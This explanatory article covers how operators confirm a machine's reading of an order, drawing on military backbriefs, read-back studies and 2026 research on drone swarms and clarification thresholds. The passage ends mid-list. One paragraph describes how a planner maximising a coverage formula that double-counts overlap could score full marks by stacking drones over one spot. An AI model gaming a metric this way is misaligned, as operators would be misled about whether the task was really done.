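# Confirming a machine's reading of an order before it acts: backbriefs, plan previews and agent transparency

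## How a machine can misread an order

Confirming an order means checking, before anyone acts on it, that the recipient is about to do what the sender meant. Soldiers, pilots and hospital staff have routines for doing this with each other. Orders to machines now need the same check, because one operator may give a whole team of uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles a goal and leave the details to software. The software can misinterpret that goal. One remedy is for it to display its interpretation in words, on a map or as a list of settings, and wait for approval. Operators may then catch the error, but they may also approve a wrong plan and watch it less closely because they approved it.

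An order that assigns a person or machine a goal, with limits and timing, is usually called a tasking. A misreading is a difference between what the person giving the order meant and what the recipient is about to do. This definition applies regardless of fault, because aircraft can end up about to do something the commander didn't intend whether the commander misspeaks or the machine mishears.

A hypothetical reconnaissance order might read, "Four aircraft, watch the river north of Bridge 3 until 0600, report vehicles moving south, keep clear of the village." A human crew that had attended the briefing would probably know what to do. A machine that has only the words needs a value for every setting, and the order leaves at least five unspecified.

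| Setting | Words in the order | Values that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Area to watch | "the river north of Bridge 3" | the north bank, or the stretch upstream |
| End time | "until 0600" | 0600 local time, or 0600 UTC |
| Objects to report | "vehicles moving south" | cars and trucks, with or without boats |
| Distance from the village | "keep clear" | 100 metres, 500 metres, 2 kilometres |
| Route if the radio link fails | none | the preset one, which takes one aircraft over the village |

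If the river comes down from the north-west and passes under the bridge heading east, the two readings of "north of" describe different areas, both of which exist on the ground. Armed forces and airlines share UTC as a reference time. If local time is three hours ahead of UTC, aircraft working to local time will return three hours before a commander who meant UTC expects them. The lost-link route is the worst of the five because no word in the order would prompt anyone to think of it.

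### From the commander's wish to the aircraft's behaviour

An order passes through six stages, and errors enter in moving from one stage to the next. The stages are what the commander wants, the words of the order, the machine's interpretation of those words, a formal task specification (the values that a planning program takes as input), a plan, and what the aircraft do.

An order can go wrong when the commander puts it into words. For example, a commander may worry that supplies will reach the enemy south of the bridge before dawn, but ask the machine to report "vehicles". If the supplies travel by barge, a machine that reports every truck has followed the order and failed the commander. Armies try to cover this gap by attaching a statement of commander's intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and desired end state. Christopher Miller, who has worked on delegation to machines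 since the 1990s, argues in *Trust and Delegation* (2014) that detecting a badly expressed order is not the subordinate's responsibility, however helpful it may be. He may be right about who is to blame, but the commander still wouldn't learn about the barges.

A machine can receive the wrong words or misinterpret the order. A speech recogniser may turn "Bridge 3" into "Bridge 2". Even when every word is correct, the machine still has to choose whether the order refers to the north bank or the upstream stretch, and it may do so without showing the operator that the order was ambiguous.

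The formal specification of an order has to be exact. A person told to "keep clear of the village" can judge the distance as things develop, but a route planner needs a number, so it uses a default that someone has set. The formal language may also have no way to express part of the order. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, described a prototype planner for uncrewed combat aircraft that let the operator pick tasks and mark required points on a map, but not yet enter things to avoid. An operator using that prototype could not have entered the last clause of the river order.

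Formulas lose meaning in quieter ways too. Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, gave free-text missions to a simulated swarm of ten drones run by language models. One mission was to cover a field of 400 by 300 metres. They reported coverage as

(Σ πr²) / A

where r is the radius of the circle of ground that each drone's camera takes in and A is the area of the field. The sum counts overlapping circles twice. Ten drones stacked over one spot, each viewing 12,000 square metres, would score 100% with nine-tenths of the field unwatched. This was a yardstick for the researchers and the drones never saw it, but a planner that had to maximise the same number could satisfy it in just that way.

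A plan can also meet every value in the specification and still be bad. If all four aircraft arrive at the river together, they run low on fuel together, and the river goes unwatched while they refuel. A specification listing four aircraft, an area and an end time does not rule this out unless someone wrote "continuously" into it.

Failures can also appear in the machine's behaviour. In the coverage mission, Iannoli and colleagues gave the models a planning tool that computed where each drone should go. GPT-5.2 got the drones to those positions in several runs but often failed to land and disarm them afterwards, and only two runs in ten counted as successes. In another mission, the models had to collect readings from humidity and temperature sensors and switch on irrigation if the field was too dry or too hot. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each gathered all the readings in nine runs out of ten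 but made the correct decision in only four. GPT-5.2 tended to water when it should not have, and DeepSeek tended to make the opposite error. The decision rule was a pair of numerical thresholds, so ambiguous wording is unlikely to explain the errors. Newer models have overtaken all six that the team tested, and the percentages are already dated. They matter less here than the fact that the failures came after the machine had the goal and, in the irrigation runs, most of the data. An operator who had approved a flawless summary of the mission beforehand would have had no warning of them.

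### Calling a play

People give machines goals so that fewer operators are needed. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) cited reports that each uncrewed aircraft then flying in Afghanistan needed four or five human controllers, who did much of their work by joystick. The US defence research agency DARPA wanted one person to control five or more aircraft. Nobody can fly five aircraft by joystick, so the operator has to delegate.

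Their model for delegation was the captain of a sports team. The captain calls a play that the team has learned in advance, and each player works out how to carry it out during the game. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) describes a similar process for robots, in which the operator selects a play from a stored collection, adjusts its parameters and commands the squad to execute it. The operator can still re-task a single robot afterwards if necessary.

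For this to work, both sides need the same definition of the play. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that delegation requires a shared hierarchical task model, a tree that breaks each task into smaller ones. In the 2002 version, "Ground Attack" consists of flying in, attacking and flying out. Suppressing air defences is an optional step, for which the model lists three methods. The tree also specifies who decides what, so the operator must supply the target, while the software may choose the route.

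Miller's worked example is a play called "Airfield Denial". The operator selects it and marks four points: a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. A planning component checks whether the mission is feasible and fills in the rest of the plan, or reports that it cannot, for instance because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. A second component continuously adjusts the plan in flight and passes instructions to the ordinary control software. Five selections can be enough to produce a plan for several aircraft. The US Air Force Research Laboratory later built a prototype control station, IMPACT, on the same principle. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes how IMPACT's programs respond when the operator calls for air surveillance of a building. One recommends a vehicle based on factors such as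 travel time and fuel, another computes a route around no-fly zones, and a third alerts the operator if the vehicle will be late.

Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate. A supervisor can set a goal, prescribe a plan, forbid certain actions or states, require others, or state a policy, which ranks outcomes by how much they matter. In the river order, "Watch the river" is a task or, read loosely, a goal. The end time and the reports are requirements, and the instruction about the village is a prohibition. The order states no policy, so if a headwind means that the last aircraft can either stay until 0600 or fly home the long way round the village, but not both, the machine has no instruction about which to give up.

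A playbook prevents some misreadings. The operator picks the play from a list, so no program has to guess which one is meant, and a blank field for "end time, local or UTC" makes an omission easier to see than it would be in a sentence. But a play's label can still mislead an operator who has forgotten that the play includes an optional step. Miller and colleagues call a language shared by both sides the most important requirement, and that operator no longer fully shares it. Plays also rest on what Miller calls the "backplane", the unstated conventions and priorities that everyone assumes. These include default behaviours such as the lost-link route, which filling in the form does not reveal.

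### Plain language

When an order comes as free speech or text, the machine must also decide which play the operator means, if any. "Watch the river" might call for a patrol along the bank, a fixed stare at the likely crossing points or a pass every half hour. The machine must also decide whether "keep clear of the village" limits its routes, where the cameras point, or both. Errors in these decisions are higher-level than a wrong parameter, and they may be harder to notice, because a wrong play with sensible settings looks like a competent plan.

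Speech is still attractive because troops under fire want their hands on a weapon and their eyes up, and people talk faster than they type. The idea is not new. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes a US Army system, the Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, that infers a soldier's intent from speech with statistical classifiers. A designer could also combine the two approaches by having a language model turn the sentence into a filled-in play and showing it to the operator. The operator could then see how the machine interpreted the order, provided they read the play.

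### The Orchestrator challenge

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, joined the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in offering up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". DIU (2026) described it as a layer of technology that translates a commander's intent from voice, text and touch into machine execution. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Warfare Group, wanted people to command in plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities, "not by clicking through menus". His list is close to Miller's list of goals, prohibitions, requirements and policy. He is asking for the content of a playbook, but without the form that makes the operator supply it.

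Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample commands from the guidance for companies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" is close to a play with its parameters attached. A harder sample tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Somebody has to define a threat, and the command does not include what the vehicles should do once one crosses.

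The same guidance requires the software to work with an intermittent radio link, and eventually with no link to the cloud. Operators must see realistic information about communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". The guidance thus acknowledges that operators can believe they have more control than they do. An intermittent radio link also limits confirmation, because the machine cannot ask its operator to confirm its reading of an order while the link is down.

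Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI partnered with two of the competing companies, on terms that limited its technology to translating commanders' speech into digital instructions and excluded operating the swarm, integrating weapons and targeting authority. This modest-sounding role still includes determining which piece of ground a phrase like "north of" refers to. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew in February, after its submission had succeeded and following an internal ethics review.

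Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* suggested that the contest might be the real test of how well humans and swarms understand each other. Its stages were meant to run over about six months. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that on 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the department announced that the programme had advanced and that results would become public when the challenge was complete. No winners or test results appear to have been published by early December.

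### Four things a check might confirm

Miller suggests that when a delegated task goes wrong, the supervisor can look for the reason by asking whether the subordinate heard the order, understood its terms in the same way, and was capable of carrying it out. Confirmation is meant to answer these questions before the machine acts. It helps to split the capability question in two, which gives four things that a check might confirm.

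When a machine repeats an order, the operator can check that it received the right words. If it repeats "until 0600", the operator learns that it did not receive "0500", but still does not know which time zone it will use.

**The machine understood them as the operator meant them.** Testing this requires the machine to show its reading in a form that could reveal a difference, such as a shaded stretch of river on the map, a time with its zone, or a list of reportable objects that includes or omits boats.

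A machine can read an order correctly and still produce a plan that doesn't fit it. It may have the correct stretch of river, the correct hour and a 500-metre limit around the village, but the planner may still send all four aircraft to refuel at once. Finding this error requires checking routes and timings, which takes longer than reading a sentence.

**The behaviour may not follow the plan.** GPT-5.2's drones reached their positions but, in many runs, did not land and disarm. A display before take-off cannot rule this out, because it comes before any wind, jamming or software lapses. At most, it can list the conditions under which an aircraft will leave its planned route and where it will then go, which for one of the four aircraft is over the village.

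## How soldiers, pilots and hospitals confirm orders

People confirm orders in four main ways: the read-back, the confirmation brief, the backbrief and the rehearsal. Pilots and hospital staff rely mostly on read-backs. Armies use all four, roughly in that sequence, and each takes longer than the last. A human crew might use them to confirm the river order as follows.

| Step | Who speaks, and when | What the crew might do | What it can expose |
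|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | The recipient, at once | Repeat "Bridge 3, until 0600" | A misheard bridge or hour |
| Confirmation brief | The subordinate leader, straight after the order | Say that they will watch the upstream stretch to give warning of supplies going south | The wrong stretch, or a mistaken purpose |
| Backbrief | The subordinate leader, after planning | Explain the routes, shifts and refuelling times | A plan that leaves the river unwatched |
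| Rehearsal | Everyone with a part, before setting out | Talk or walk through the night on a map | Clashes between crews, and steps that nobody planned |

### Read-back

When an air traffic controller gives a pilot an instruction, such as a new altitude, the pilot repeats it with the aircraft's call sign. The controller compares this read-back with the instruction and corrects any difference. Controllers call this check "hearback", and the read-back achieves little without it. International rules require a read-back where a mistake could cause a collision, including for altitudes, headings and permission to enter a runway.

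Kim Cardosi, a researcher at the US Department of Transportation, studied recordings of controllers and pilots talking by radio. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1993) covered about 48 hours of tape from eight control centres. The tapes held 5,032 transmissions to pilots, of which 3,576 were clearances (instructions such as to manoeuvre or change frequency). Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996) did the same for 8,444 clearances from approach control, which handles the busier airspace around airports. Fewer than 1% of messages led to a communication error in either study, and longer messages led to more errors.

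Controllers corrected roughly nine in ten wrong read-backs on the en-route tapes, but nearer six in ten in approach control. Errors were so rare that these shares rest on some dozens of cases, and the gap between the two settings may be partly chance. If 1% of read-backs were wrong and controllers missed four in ten of those, the pilot and controller would have different values in mind after four clearances in every thousand. That is a good record for a check that takes a few seconds, but the person who gave the order can still miss an error in the read-back, even when listening for one.

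The tapes also capture only spoken errors. If a pilot repeats an altitude correctly but then dials in a different one, the recording contains no error. Some radar systems can detect this mistake by reading the selected altitude from the aircraft. If the controller gives the wrong altitude, an accurate read-back confirms the wrong altitude.

Hospitals have a similar problem when a laboratory telephones an urgent result to a ward. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, made reading back these results a safety requirement in 2003. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004), in *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, had laboratory staff ask whoever answered to repeat the message. Staff found errors in 29 of 822 calls (3.5%) and could correct them before hanging up.

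The hospital figure is several times the aviation one, though the studies counted different things and pilots use standard phrases that wards lack. The 29 errors include only those the caller noticed. If laboratory staff miss wrong read-backs as often as approach controllers do, there were more. The hospital study had no comparison group of calls without read-back, so it does not show how many of the errors would have been discovered later anyway, for example when the written report arrived. Even so, read-back found many mistakes, one in every 28 calls, for little effort.

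### What an echo leaves open

The psychologist Herbert Clark and several colleagues developed a theory of grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) divides each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents something, and the other then gives evidence of having understood it. The two share what was presented only after the second phase is complete. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) adds that people stop seeking evidence when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

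Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence that a listener has understood. The listener can keep paying attention, go on to a relevant next remark, acknowledge with a word like "right", demonstrate what they took the speaker to mean, or repeat the speaker's own words. The list runs roughly from weakest to strongest, so verbatim repetition ranks above a paraphrase. That ranking is misleading for orders, because repetition is excellent evidence that the listener heard the words but much poorer evidence of what the listener takes them to mean. Repetition suits exact content, such as telephone numbers, which Clark and Brennan observe people repeating piece by piece.

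A little probability makes the difference plain. Suppose that the order to watch "the river north of Bridge 3" means the upstream stretch, and that the commander wants to know whether the crew has understood this or is preparing to watch the north bank. After the crew answers,

odds that they are right = earlier odds × P(answer | right reading) / P(answer | wrong reading)

A crew with either reading would be equally likely to repeat "the river north of Bridge 3", so the fraction is 1 and the commander learns nothing. Suppose the crew instead answers, "We'll cover it from the bridge up to the weir." If half of the crews with the right reading would say something like this, but only one in fifty of those with the wrong reading would, the fraction is 25, and odds of 3 to 1 become 75 to 1. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any confirmation step. An answer is informative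 only to the extent that a recipient with the wrong reading would have answered differently.

A paraphrase can therefore be just as ambiguous as the order, as "We'll keep eyes on the water north of the crossing" is. A worked plan is usually stronger evidence because the crew has to draw the patrol line along one stretch of river or the other. A paraphrase can also lose details that an echo would keep. For example, a crew that promises to stay "until dawn" has left out the hour. It makes sense to repeat the numbers exactly and explain the rest.

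Clark and Brennan argue that speakers and listeners try to keep their combined effort low, so for most purposes they accept a quick "got it" as evidence of understanding. But the people who decide that this is enough are the same people who would be unaware of a misunderstanding. Armies therefore require stronger evidence that an order has been understood.

### Confirmation briefs and backbriefs

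The US Army's manual *The Operations Process* (2019) defines a confirmation brief as one that subordinate leaders give the higher commander immediately after receiving an order. They explain their understanding of the commander's intent, their own tasks and how their unit's mission relates to those of other units. In a backbrief, which takes place after they have had time to plan, subordinates review with the commander how they intend to accomplish the mission.

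Older Army publications used the word "backbrief" for two different checks. *Types of Rehearsals*, from a 1991 Army lessons-learned newsletter, describes both. In the first, subordinates repeat to the commander what he wants them to do and why. They do this where they received the order, before anyone leaves, and they must identify the implied tasks as well as the stated ones. An implied task is something the order requires but doesn't state. For example, "until 0600" implies that the aircraft must refuel in turns, and a crew that doesn't mention this has probably not thought about it yet.

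The second backbrief comes after the subordinate has made a plan, and covers how the unit will carry out the mission. Ideally, the two sides meet overlooking the ground, where it would be obvious if someone pointed to the wrong bank. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to an Army manual on fire support, applies the same two briefings to the officer who plans artillery fire, and warns commanders not to assume that this officer understands the mission. Both publications recommend further backbriefs when people are tired or a new commander has arrived.

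A backbrief can also expose the commander's own mistakes. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a 1998 Army newsletter, says commanders should use it to find problems in their own concept of the operation as well as the subordinate's. An early backbrief lets them clarify their intent while the subordinate is still weighing options. In the river example, a commander who worries about supplies but asked only for "vehicles" may notice the omission when the crew explains a careful plan for watching the roads. The crew has made no error, so a read-back would not have revealed the problem.

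The same name can refer to briefings with different contents. In the Marine Corps University training lesson *8-23 Brief Purpose*, the confirmation brief also covers how subordinates intend to accomplish the mission, which the Army leaves to the backbrief. Its companion lesson, *8-22 Confirmation Brief*, places the briefing after a set of transition drills, as a source of "last minute feedback". If a designer promises that a drone control station will give a "backbrief", it is therefore still unclear whether the station will repeat the task or explain the plan.

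These procedures take time, and they take longer when participants do not share a language. The Five Coat Consulting Group's *The Back Brief* reports that missions with the Afghan police and army needed back briefs in three languages. Units accepted the delay because a leader can judge whether a team understood an order by hearing the team repeat it in its own words.

### Rehearsal

Rehearsing a unit's plan exposes different errors from briefing it, because the participants go through the actions instead of listening to one person describe them. *The Warfighter Handbook* (2025), a draft guide for US Army small-unit leaders, lists several purposes of rehearsal, including practising essential tasks, revealing weaknesses in the plan and coordinating subordinate elements.

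Briefings are least useful for coordination. If a separate crew flew each of the four aircraft over the river, each crew could give a correct backbrief about its own flight, including a sensible time to refuel, and all four could still have picked the same time. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* describes a combined arms rehearsal, which a headquarters holds after subordinate units have issued their own orders, to check that their plans fit together and will achieve the higher commander's intent. If the crews talked through the night together, hour by hour, someone would probably notice that they all planned to refuel at 0200, leaving nobody over the river.

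The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), since replaced by a newer edition, describes rehearsals ranging from a talk over a network or a map to a full-dress rehearsal with every participating soldier and system. The full-dress version produces the most detailed understanding, but it takes the most time and may attract the enemy's attention. A "rock drill" falls between these in scale, with leaders moving markers across a small copy of the terrain. The manual recommends it to reinforce the backbrief, since everyone can see the sequence of tasks. The manual also assigns a recorder, who ends the rehearsal by restating any changes the commander has directed, as a kind of read-back.

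Under pressure, units cut these steps down. *Types of Rehearsals* reported that 38% of task forces at the Army's combat training centres used backbriefs as their only form of rehearsal, and called this unfortunate because a backbrief exposes fewer problems than a hands-on rehearsal. More recently, the U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* described a task force that used a reduced version when in contact with the enemy, gathering fewer people around a map in a dry riverbed or a garage.

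Even a full rehearsal usually follows the plan. Army trainers have complained that the opposing force in most rehearsals does exactly what the unit wants, and that rehearsals seldom cover contingencies or losses. Participants can leave with an excellent understanding of the plan without having worked out what they will do if something goes wrong.

### When events broke the plan

Commander's intent matters most when the plan stops working. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000), Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel, tested whether officers who had briefed their orders back would then act as their commander wanted. The participants came from four active-duty battalions: two tank, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry.

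Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write a battalion order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. This preparation was more thorough than most real operations would allow.

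An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, events kept the companies from completing their specific mission, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objectives. In the other, the missions had gone smoothly, and each company commander had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the battalion commander's statement of intent contained enough information to guide a response.

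The battalion commanders described how they expected each company commander to respond, then compared that with the actual response. There were 32 episodes, two reports for each of 16 company commanders. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of the 32 (53%).

Shattuck thought 17 matches out of 32 responses was too generous a count. In three of the 17, the company commander had misinterpreted the available information and arrived at the matching decision by coincidence. In three others, the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander had described, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 of the 32 matched, or 34%.

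The people whose intent was being interpreted had both answers in front of them, yet they accepted three responses that an outside observer considered substantially different. A commander listening to an ordinary backbrief has even less to go on, because the commander hasn't had to write down the right answer first.

Company commanders who matched the intent had usually started by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who did not match the intent generally did not refer to the statement. Some stuck to their assigned task after an event elsewhere had put the battalion's larger goals at risk, while a few would not act until they had more information. The two levels of command sometimes disagreed about the meaning of standard military terms. Shattuck gives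 the example of "delay", which could lead a subordinate to the wrong decision if the commander defines it differently.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not appear to match more often. With only 16 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The study cannot show whether backbriefs work, because every company gave one and there was no group without them for comparison. Without backbriefs, the rate might have been 15%, in which case they more than doubled it, or it might have been the same. The sample is also small. If the 32 episodes were independent, a 95% confidence interval around the stricter figure would run from about 20% to 52%. The real uncertainty is larger, because each officer contributed two episodes and each battalion eight, so the episodes were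 not independent.

The 34% figure does not measure how often subordinates understand orders. The investigator wrote the situation reports to break the plan, and the companies' decisions might have matched the battalion commander's almost every time if events had gone as expected. A mismatch also didn't always mean that a commander had misread the intent. One commander decided to move a unit with too little time left before the enemy attacked, a tactical mistake that someone who understood the intent perfectly could still make. And since the standard was agreement with the battalion commander, a different but equally good decision would have counted as a failure.

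The study does show that trained officers can receive a written order with a statement of intent, plan for a week, brief the plan to the person who gave the order, and still often act differently from what that person expects. A backbrief about the plan leaves this disagreement hidden, because neither side has to say what should happen when the plan no longer fits. Suppose the river crew sees a column of trucks stop two kilometres short of the bridge and start unloading. After giving the same backbrief, one crew might follow the column because the commander cares about supplies, while another might return to its patrol line because the trucks are no longer moving south.

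Shattuck proposed a training exercise to bring such differences out. An officer writes three to five situation reports that disrupt the plan but leave the commander's intent achievable. The commander reasons aloud on video about what each subordinate should do, and the subordinates do the same separately. They then watch the recordings together and look for where their reasoning diverged. In terms of the probability formula, the exercise elicits answers that would differ depending on whether a subordinate understood the purpose or only the task.

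### What carries over to machines

The distinction between checking words, meaning and plan applies fairly easily to machines. A control station can repeat "0600" to check the words, shade a stretch of river to check the meaning, and draw four routes to check the plan. Each display can expose errors that the others miss. But the human procedures depend on qualities of the person who answers, which a machine may lack.

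Soldiers in the same army have attended similar schools and practised the same drills, so a short answer can leave much unsaid. Even then, Shattuck's officers sometimes disagreed about standard terms. An operator and a planning program have much less in common. When a crew leader says "we'll keep clear of the village", the commander can assume that this includes the flight home, but somebody has to check whether a machine's plan does too.

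Subordinates can also object or ask questions. Shattuck describes a brigade commander whose long written statement of intent consisted mostly of detailed instructions to each unit. When a battalion commander asked for clarification at a later briefing, the brigade commander replied with some frustration that the battalion had to get one particular task right because otherwise another force would not get through. Shattuck considered this reply a clearer statement of intent than the written one. A program that silently fills a gap with a default value will never prompt such a reply, although designers can build in some ability to ask.

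Commanders judge the manner of an answer as well as its content. If an officer pauses before naming the refuelling time, or becomes vague about the far bank, the commander is likely to ask another question. A synthetic voice can sound just as steady when two readings of an order are almost equally likely as when one is certain. A designer could add a confidence score, but most operators have far more practice at noticing hesitation in people than at interpreting a machine's 70%.

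Fluency is also weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a machine. A soldier who has misunderstood an order will struggle to explain it correctly, because the explanation and the later action come from the same understanding. A language model can paraphrase an order well from its text while a separate planner works from different values. The paraphrase is evidence about the aircraft only if the software generates it from the settings the aircraft will use.

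Machines have an advantage in rehearsal because a simulator can run a whole night's mission in far less than a night, without tiring anyone or moving vehicles where the enemy can see them. It can also run Shattuck's exercise. Before approving the river plan, the operator could ask what the aircraft would do if the trucks stopped, one aircraft had to leave early or the radio link failed. Provided the simulator uses the same software and settings as the aircraft and someone thinks to ask about the radio link, it would show the route over the village, which no repetition of the order would have revealed.

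## Deciding which orders need confirmation

Once the machine has interpreted an order, the first choice is whether it should act at once or stop and confirm. Delegating would save an operator little work if every change of camera angle needed approval. But with no confirmation at all, the operator would discover a misreading only when the aircraft were in the wrong place.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule is to confirm when

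(1 − p) × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the machine's reading is right, d is the catch rate (the share of misreadings that confirmation exposes), L is the loss from acting on a misreading and c is the cost of confirming. The left side is the loss that confirmation should prevent on average.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the machine has misread the river order, that confirmation would expose 70% of misreadings, and that a misreading would lose 60 minutes of coverage. Confirming then saves 0.05 × 0.7 × 60 = 2.1 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes half a minute. With these invented figures, the machine should skip confirmation only if its chance of error is below 0.5 / (0.7 × 60), or about 1.2%.

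The answer changes with the circumstances:

| Situation | Change to the figures | Expected saving | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | none | 2.1 min | 0.5 min | Confirm |
| The operator would notice the error and redirect the aircraft within 10 minutes | L = 10 | 0.35 min | 0.5 min | Act |
| Trucks are already near the bridge, so each minute of delay matters six times as much | c = 3 | 2.1 min | 3 min | Act |
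| A busy operator only glances at the screen | d = 0.2 | 0.6 min | 0.5 min | Confirm, barely |

Reversibility matters because it limits L. Sending an aircraft to the wrong bank wastes a few minutes if someone is watching, but nobody can undo a flight over the village. Time pressure makes confirmation less useful because it makes delay more harmful and probably lowers the catch rate.

The aircraft can sometimes avoid the choice. Both readings of "north of Bridge 3" begin with a flight to Bridge 3, so the aircraft could take off immediately and the operator could confirm the stretch of river during the flight, which brings c close to zero.

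The 5% also combines misreadings that have little in common. It is better to multiply the chance, catch rate and loss for each one, then add the products. A large L is a reason to confirm only if the check can expose the error. If the confirmation screen omits the lost-link route over the village, for example, d is zero and that misreading adds nothing to the sum, however bad the flight would be. The rule also assumes that operators never reject a correct reading. If they sometimes do, the time wasted belongs in c.

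### Setting thresholds from costs

Researchers have weighed the value of asking a question against its drawbacks for decades. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea partly to Eric Horvitz, whose principles for software that shares control with its user include using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties while taking those drawbacks into account.

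*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies similar reasoning to robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The operator fills in a table of penalties. In Derner's example, the penalty is 5 for executing an ambiguous instruction, 1 for asking about a clear one and 0 for asking about an ambiguous one. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, the average penalty is 5(1 − p) for executing and p for asking, so the robot should execute only when p is above 5/6. The penalty for executing an unsafe instruction is 20, which raises the threshold to 18/19 if the instruction is either clear or unsafe.

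Derner fitted the system on household instructions and then tested it unchanged in two new robot settings, using three small language models. On household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28 per item, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the simpler methods. In the new settings, its penalty was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly higher. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. Each decision took eleven model runs, compared with one for a direct prompt, which could matter on a small computer in the field.

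*AmbiK* (2025) describes another approach, conformal prediction. The software uses past examples to narrow the possible actions to a short list that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The robot acts if the list has one option and asks if it has more. Derner objects that this guarantee applies only to the list and doesn't account for the consequences of the resulting action. A designer who chose 95% for every order would treat a camera setting and a flight over the village as equally serious.

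### What a question is worth

Some questions are worth much more than others, but the break-even rule treats confirmation as one fixed step. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for estimating a question's value before asking it.

REVOIR has a language model list several intents the user might have and score how well each fits the conversation. The scores become weights, which serve as estimates of how likely each intent is. The model then proposes questions. For each question, it simulates the answer a user would give under each intent, updates the weights and estimates how good the resulting action would be. The value of asking is the average of these estimates minus a penalty for making the user read and answer the question. REVOIR asks the question if this value exceeds the value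 of acting now.

Suppose the machine estimates a 70% chance that the order means the upstream stretch and a 30% chance that it means the north bank, and watching the correct one yields 60 minutes of useful coverage. Acting now yields 0.7 × 60 = 42 minutes on average. If asking takes half a minute and the operator answers correctly, it yields 59.5 minutes.

Suppose the machine also can't tell whether the commander is worried about ammunition or fuel, and gives each a 50% chance. Asking about this would remove more uncertainty than asking about the river. But the answer is useless if the aircraft would fly the same routes and report the same trucks either way. A method that picks the question that reduces uncertainty most would then choose the wrong one.

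The value of acting can also include what the machine would learn from a later correction. If the operator would notice aircraft heading for the wrong bank and redirect them, losing one minute, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 59 = 59.7 minutes, slightly more than asking.

The team tested REVOIR on household tasks in a text simulation, where an agent had to prepare meals that suited a user's unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR even scored around 6 percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. These results came from a version whose prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without them, REVOIR scored about 50%, so the examples account for some of its lead.

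A second test used ambiguous factual questions, and in one version the user could correct a wrong answer. With one small model and a moderate limit on message length, REVOIR asked an average of 5.2 questions without corrections. Allowing corrections reduced this to 2.4 questions plus 1.2 corrections, and the answers were slightly better. But at the tightest length limit, allowing corrections raised the combined number of questions and corrections from 1.9 to 2.2.

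The researchers also tested ordinary reasoning agents, which decide for themselves when to ask. These generally asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort rose. They seem to have used the extra reasoning to improve their answer to the question they assumed the user meant. A drone planner could fail in the same way, spending longer refining a patrol of the wrong bank. Designers therefore can't assume that more reasoning will make a model ask when it should.

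A language model played the user in all these experiments. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, which is decent support for the question-answering test but little evidence about operators under stress. The bigger weakness for military use is that REVOIR's weights come from the model's own scores. In the question-answering test, REVOIR also used these weights to estimate how likely the user was to correct it. If the model wrongly gives the north bank a 99% probability, REVOIR will assign almost no value to asking. REVOIR also can't account for the upstream stretch if it is missing from the list, because its simulated users only want options on the list.

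### Execute, confirm or repeat

A study from Mälardalen University in Sweden put confidence thresholds into a voice interface for drones. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, used a speech recogniser to transcribe each command and a small language model to turn the text into an action, a target and a confidence score. Their policy has two thresholds:

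- If confidence is below the lower threshold, the software asks the operator to repeat the command.
- Between the thresholds, it asks for confirmation.
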